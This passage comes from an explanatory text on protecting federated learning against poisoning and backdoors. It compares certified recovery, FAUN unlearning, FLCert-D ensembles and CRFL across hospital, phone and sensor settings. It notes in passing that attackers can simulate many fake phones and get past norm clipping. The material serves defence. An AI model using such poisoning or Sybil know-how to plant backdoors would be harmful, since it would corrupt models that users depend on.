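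Storing every update in the common budget would take 4.4 TB for a 44 MB model. If the server stored updates from only half of the clients in a tenth of the rounds, it would need 220 GB. If it returned to round 800, it would have to repeat about 200 rounds instead of 1,000. It would have to go back much further if the attack began early.

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because, under certain assumptions, the repaired model is within a proven distance of one retrained from scratch. The proof does not cover individual predictions. If the server misses an attacker, the retrained model would contain that attacker's backdoor too, so being close to it would not protect users. Users also have the poisoned model until the repair. The server needs to store individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

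Researchers are still working on faster repairs. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) introduces FAUN, which uses adversarial updates to remove the effects of poisoning from a model.

A group ensemble makes repairs much simpler. If the server identifies 10 malicious phones, at most 10 of FLCert-D's 500 models have received their updates. Removing the phones and retraining those 10 groups takes about 1,000 updates, 1% of the original training. This produces exactly the ensemble the server would have got by training without the attackers from the start.

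### Hospitals, phones and sensors

Ten hospitals could form five pairs and train one model per pair. Each hospital could store all five models, which would take up 220 MB, and run the vote on its own computers. If all five models agree on a scan, two malicious hospitals cannot change the result. Accuracy would fall because each model learns from only a fifth of the data, and it could fall a lot if the hospitals treat very different patients. Secure aggregation hides little between two partners, so they would need a separate agreement on how they may use each other's updates. For a risk score based on logistic regression, the hospitals would also have enough computing power for CRFL's 1,000 passes, which would protect them against limited tampering with their data in a single round.

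FLCert-D's vote is also practical when the devices are phones and a server makes the predictions. However, the common budget understates the training it would need, because real phone networks are much larger than 1,000 devices. If 100 phones train in each of 500 rounds, a single model needs 50,000 sessions, and most phones in a network of a million never take part. Five hundred such models need 25 million sessions, or 25 per phone. Each phone could probably manage that, but the network as a whole would do 500 times as much work as for a single model.

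The groups would then contain 2,000 phones each, large enough for secure aggregation and for replacing phones that drop out. But even when the vote is unanimous, the defence withstands at most 250 malicious phones, or 0.025% of the million. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate many fake phones on one powerful computer. The certificate is therefore of little use unless the operator can make fake phones hard to register. If it can't, an alternative is a single model with norm clipping, which takes far less computation and also works with secure aggregation, though a determined attacker can get past it.

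A battery-powered sensor that makes its own predictions can rarely run more than a few passes per prediction. It can take part in ordinary training and leave the filtering to the server, if the server is allowed to see the updates. Adversarial training would drain its battery, and 500 models would not fit in its memory.

A small vote may still be possible if the model is tiny. Fifteen models with 200,000 weights each take up 3 MB at 8 bits per weight, and a unanimous vote withstands seven malicious clients. If running all 15 models on every reading takes too much computation, the sensor can use one of them for routine readings and send a gateway only the readings that might set off an alarm. The gateway then runs the full vote. The sensor should select these readings by applying a fixed threshold to the raw values, since a poisoned model could fail to flag the readings that matter.
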